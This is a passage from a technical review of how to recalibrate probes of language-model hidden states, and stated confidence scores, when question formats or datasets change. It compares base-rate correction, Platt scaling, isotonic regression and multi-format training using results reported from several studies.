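From TriviaQA to MATH-500, this factor is (0.944/0.056) / (0.73/0.27), or about 6.2.

Xi and colleagues don't give the probe's mean score on MATH-500, but the ECE implies that it is at least 0.944 − 0.398 = 0.546, and exactly that if the probe was underconfident in every bin. In that case, the mean score of about 0.55 has odds of 1.22. Multiplying these by 6.2 gives 7.6, which is a probability of about 0.88. Because the correction is a concave function of the score, the mean corrected score would be at most 0.88, so an ECE of at least 0.06 would remain.

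The base-rate correction assumes that only the proportion of right answers changed, which doesn't hold here. If that were true, the mean score would have risen. For a perfectly calibrated probe with Brier score B and a proportion π of right answers, right answers have a mean score of 1 − B/π and wrong answers have a mean of B/(1 − π). On TriviaQA, B = 0.081 and π = 0.729, so these means are 0.89 and 0.30. The mean on MATH-500 should then have been 0.944 × 0.89 + 0.056 × 0.30 = 0.86, for an ECE of about 0.09. If the actual mean was 0.55, most of the error arose because the probe scored hidden states lower on mathematics than on trivia. The correction adds 1.83 to every logit, but raising the mean score to the accuracy would take at least 2.64.

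The same correction would worsen calibration on EntityQuestions, where the unchanged probe stayed calibrated because its scores had already fallen with accuracy. Multiplying the odds by this dataset's ratio, 0.135, would turn a score of 0.9 into 0.55. A change in accuracy alone therefore doesn't justify the correction. A user first has to compare the mean score with the accuracy on the new questions.

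### What each repair needs and what it can fix

Graded answers in the new format allow repairs that don't rely on this assumption. These repairs differ in how much information they need and which errors they can correct.

| Repair | Needed from the new format | What it can correct | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate correction | accuracy | a change in the proportion of right answers | wrong if the hidden states move |
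| Fitted constant shift | graded answers | logits that are all too high or too low by the same amount | can't change how spread out the scores are |
| Platt scaling | graded answers | a shift and a wrong spread | can't fit irregular errors |
| Isotonic regression | more graded answers | any error that leaves the order intact | overfits small samples and creates ties |
| Guessing formula | number of options | the effect of blind guessing | ignores recognition and tempting options |
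| New probe | graded answers and their hidden states | lost ranking as well as wrong probabilities | can't recover information missing from the hidden states |
| Training on mixed formats | graded answers in each format | ranking and probabilities in those formats | may fail on a format left out of training |

The guessing formula is the only repair in the table that needs no answers, graded or ungraded. It applies when a probe trained on multiple-choice answers has to score open-ended ones. It turns scores below 1/k negative, and setting those to zero loses their ranking. The formula could also be a first step, followed by a fitted shift to correct for whatever guessing doesn't explain.

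Rescaling can't restore a lost ranking, except that Platt scaling can flip a completely reversed one with a negative scale a. Isotonic regression can't do this because its curve never decreases.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) measured this limit on forecasts about three biological datasets. It rescaled the forecasts by fitting a scale and a shift separately for each dataset. This changed the resolution, the part of the Brier score that reflects how well the forecasts separate likely from unlikely outcomes, by at most 0.004 for any of the seven forecasters. The paper also notes that this repair cannot be used for a new type of experiment until some of its outcomes are known.

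### A correction fitted on one dataset may not fit another

Xi and colleagues tested whether a correction fitted once, on questions that are easy to grade, can be used on other questions. They fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression to the confidence that their models stated in words on TriviaQA, then applied both corrections unchanged to EntityQuestions, NQ-open and SimpleQA-Verified. The table gives the ECE.

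| Model | Scores | TriviaQA | Mean of the other three sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | stated confidence | 0.178 | 0.542 |
| Qwen3-14B | after Platt scaling | 0.047 | 0.294 |
| Qwen3-14B | after isotonic regression | 0.013 | 0.274 |
| Ministral-3-8B | stated confidence | 0.247 | 0.634 |
| Ministral-3-8B | after Platt scaling | 0.067 | 0.341 |
| Ministral-3-8B | after isotonic regression | 0.020 | 0.316 |

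Isotonic regression nearly eliminated the error on TriviaQA but only halved it on the other sets. By comparison, the Qwen probe had an average ECE of 0.056 on those three sets without recalibration.

If answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right 80% of the time on one dataset and 30% on another, no single recalibration function can be correct for both. The same applies to a probe if its scores don't fall when the questions get harder. A low ECE after recalibration is therefore weak evidence that the probe is calibrated on any format whose graded answers weren't used to fit the recalibration function.

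Another experiment by Xi and colleagues separates the values of the scores from their order. They fine-tuned Qwen3-14B to state its confidence. The training target was either the probe's score or the share of the model's sampled answers to a question that were right. They then made hybrid targets that took the order from one kind and the values from the other.

| Order of the targets | Values of the targets | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, other three sets |
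|---|---|---|---|
| share right | share right | 0.096 | 0.228 |
| share right | probe | 0.047 | 0.233 |
| probe | share right | 0.075 | 0.145 |
| probe | probe | 0.024 | 0.113 |

Changing only the target values, which rescales them monotonically, halved the ECE on TriviaQA but had no effect on the other sets. Using the probe's order improved calibration on TriviaQA and the other sets. Better ranking can therefore help calibration on new questions, probably because scores that track question difficulty also fall when a whole dataset is harder. This evidence comes from fine-tuned models, not from adjusting a finished probe.

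The error can even change direction with difficulty. Michael and colleagues found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A correction that lowers confidence to suit hard questions would increase the error if it were also applied to the easiest ones.

Whether a correction transfers may also depend on the kind of thinking a task requires. In *Confidence is Not Universal*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained models to state calibrated confidence and found two families of tasks, one centred on reasoning and the other on retrieving or copying information. The training transferred within each family but worsened both calibration and accuracy across families. Splitting confidence into uncertainty about the reasoning and uncertainty about the location of the evidence restored the transfer. The failure of Xi and colleagues' probe on MATH-500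 fits this division, since TriviaQA mostly requires recall. If the division also holds for probes, a correction might carry over better between two formats of the same mathematics problems than between free answers to trivia and free answers to mathematics.

However, the model that Xi and colleagues fine-tuned to state the probe's TriviaQA scores did much better on MATH-500 than the probe did. Its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.053 and an AUROC of 0.872, even though the fine-tuning data contained no mathematics. Part of the low ECE comes from high accuracy, since a model fine-tuned in the same way on its original confidence had an ECE of 0.081. But its Brier score was 0.077, better than the 0.087 it would have had if it had always stated its accuracy of 90.4% as its confidence. Xi and colleagues treat the MATH-500 result as a reference point and claim calibration only for factual questions.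 Like the results for Kapoor and colleagues' fine-tuned estimators, it suggests that fine-tuning the model can transfer better than a frozen probe.

### How many graded answers does recalibration need?

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) provide the closest test of recalibration after a move from multiple choice to free answers, though their predictors aren't probes. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to read a question, an answer and the name of the model that wrote it, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. The training data came from eight models, which explained their choice of option in free text on MMLU and answered without options on TriviaQA. A judging model graded the answers on both, so the grading method stayed the same, but the subject changed along with the format.

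The table gives results for predicting whether Llama-3.1-8B's TriviaQA answers are right.

| Predictor | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on MMLU | 0.105 | 0.896 |
| Trained on MMLU, recalibrated on 5% of the TriviaQA data | 0.031 | 0.896 |
| Trained on MMLU and TriviaQA | 0.046 | 0.910 |
| Trained on TriviaQA | 0.029 | 0.905 |
| Trained on TriviaQA, using only Llama's answers | 0.023 | 0.895 |

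The MMLU predictor ranked TriviaQA answers as well as the predictor trained on Llama's own TriviaQA answers, so only its probabilities needed repair. Xiao and colleagues used spline calibration, which fits a smooth curve from scores to observed accuracy. Fitting the curve to a 5% sample, roughly 700 answers, removed most of the excess error. Frozen probes may not do as well, because their ranking often gets worse in a new format too.

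The result also depended on the recalibration method. Xiao and colleagues trained one predictor with an unsuitable batch size, and its ECE was 0.146 before recalibration. Isotonic regression lowered it to 0.034 and spline calibration to 0.052, but Platt scaling only to 0.102. For predictors already well calibrated on TriviaQA, Platt scaling raised the ECE by 0.013 on average and isotonic regression by 0.005, while spline calibration and temperature scaling lowered it slightly.

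The harm from Platt scaling is surprising. In the form Guo and colleagues give, setting a = 1 and b′ = 0 leaves every score unchanged, so with enough data the method shouldn't make a calibrated predictor much worse. Applying the same function to probabilities instead of logits compresses the scores, and no values of a and b′ leave them all unchanged. Xiao and colleagues describe Platt scaling as compressing the output probabilities, so this may explain the harm.

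A rough calculation shows what smaller samples can achieve. To find out how far the mean score is from the accuracy, a user can grade n randomly chosen answers and average the differences between outcome and score. The standard error of this average is at most about √(B/n), where B is the Brier score in the new format. Two standard errors give these margins:

| Graded answers | Margin if B = 0.20 | Margin if B = 0.08 |
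|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.13 | ±0.08 |
| 200 | ±0.06 | ±0.04 |
| 700 | ±0.03 | ±0.02 |

*Open-LLM-Leaderboard* found that removing the options from MMLU questions lowered accuracy by 6 to 13 percentage points. With a Brier score of 0.20, an error of that size could easily go undetected in a sample of 50 graded answers, and 200 would be only just enough to detect the smaller errors. Platt scaling needs more graded answers because it also has to estimate the spread of the scores. If nearly all answers are right, the limiting factor is the number of wrong ones. At the accuracy seen on MATH-500, a sample of 50 contains about three wrong answers, and one sample in 18 contains none.

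*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) recommends fitting a temperature on a few hundred labelled items whenever the domain changes. Its evidence comes from models that sort texts into fixed categories, such as the topics of news headlines. A temperature may not be enough for a correctness probe, because it rescales the probe's logits but cannot add a constant to them.

Recalibration may need fewer graded answers if a model has already learned how calibration varies. *Few-Shot Recalibration of Language Models* (2024) trained a recalibrator that takes a few ungraded examples from a new mixture of MMLU subjects and predicts the precision of answers above each confidence threshold. With five examples, it reached the target precision in 81% of cases. These experiments used only multiple-choice questions, and applying the same approach across formats would require training data from many formats.

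Restoring the ranking may not take many graded answers either. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* found that 50 labelled examples were enough to estimate a new direction for a task, in under five minutes on a consumer graphics card, and that 100 examples did no better. Srey and colleagues found that their probes' AUROC reached a useful level with 128 to 256 training answers and improved little after that. Both results are about ranking, not calibration. A user who retrains a probe on a small sample should recalibrate it on separate graded answers, or use cross-validation, because the probe's scores on its own training answers will usually be too extreme.

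### Training on several formats at once

A probe trained on a mixture of formats can learn a separate correction for each one. Without a penalty on large weights, logistic regression reaches its optimum when

Σ (p_i − y_i) = 0 and Σ (p_i − y_i) h_i = 0

where p_i is the score of answer i, y_i is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and h_i is its hidden state. Suppose some weighted sum of the numbers in h equals 1 for multiple-choice answers and 0 for free ones. The second condition then makes the errors p_i − y_i add up to zero within each format, so the mean score matches the accuracy in both. Linear probes can often tell kinds of prompt apart almost perfectly, so this may hold approximately in practice. It fixes only the mean for each format, though, and it offers no guarantee for a format that is missing from the training data.

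Xiao and colleagues trained a predictor on both MMLU and TriviaQA. It had a higher AUROC on both datasets than predictors trained on one dataset, for each of the two models tested. Its ECE on MMLU was also lower, at 0.022 for Llama and 0.015 for Gemma-3-27B. On TriviaQA, the ECE rose from 0.029 to 0.046 for Llama and stayed about the same for Gemma. Llama's 0.046 is still much better than the 0.105 of the predictor trained without TriviaQA answers, but recalibrating that predictor on 700 answers gave an even lower ECE for Llama.

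Training truth probes on a variety of tasks also improves their performance on tasks outside the training data. In *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) collected right and wrong responses from 49 datasets covering 17 kinds of task. Their probes used selected attention-head outputs at the last token, which worked better than the hidden states. They tested the probes for Llama-2-7B-chat on eight datasets of short answers, summaries and sentence completions.

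| Training data | Accuracy, logistic regression | Accuracy, mass-mean probe |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4% | 50.7% |
| 41 datasets from other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| The same, plus other datasets from the test task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| All datasets, including the test dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

Variety in the training data mattered more than quantity, since ten examples per dataset did about as well as 800. But logistic regression lost about ten percentage points of accuracy when its training data contained nothing from the test task. These accuracies were measured at a fixed threshold, so a probe whose scores were all far too extreme could do as well as a calibrated one. Many of the wrong responses were written by GPT models or chosen at random, and a model's own errors may be harder to detect.

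Srey and colleagues tested a larger change of format. They trained linear probes on their seven pooled datasets, which covered all three formats, and applied the probes to single claims from long texts that three models had written about people, cities, films and other subjects. For comparison, they trained separate probes on 256 labelled claims from biographies and tested them on the other subjects.

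The pooled probes had seen no labelled claims, but overall they ranked claims about as well as these specialised probes and as methods that need no training. However, the best method varied by model and subject, and the AUROC was close to chance in several cases. Srey and colleagues therefore propose starting with pooled probes and adapting them once labelled claims from the new setting are available.
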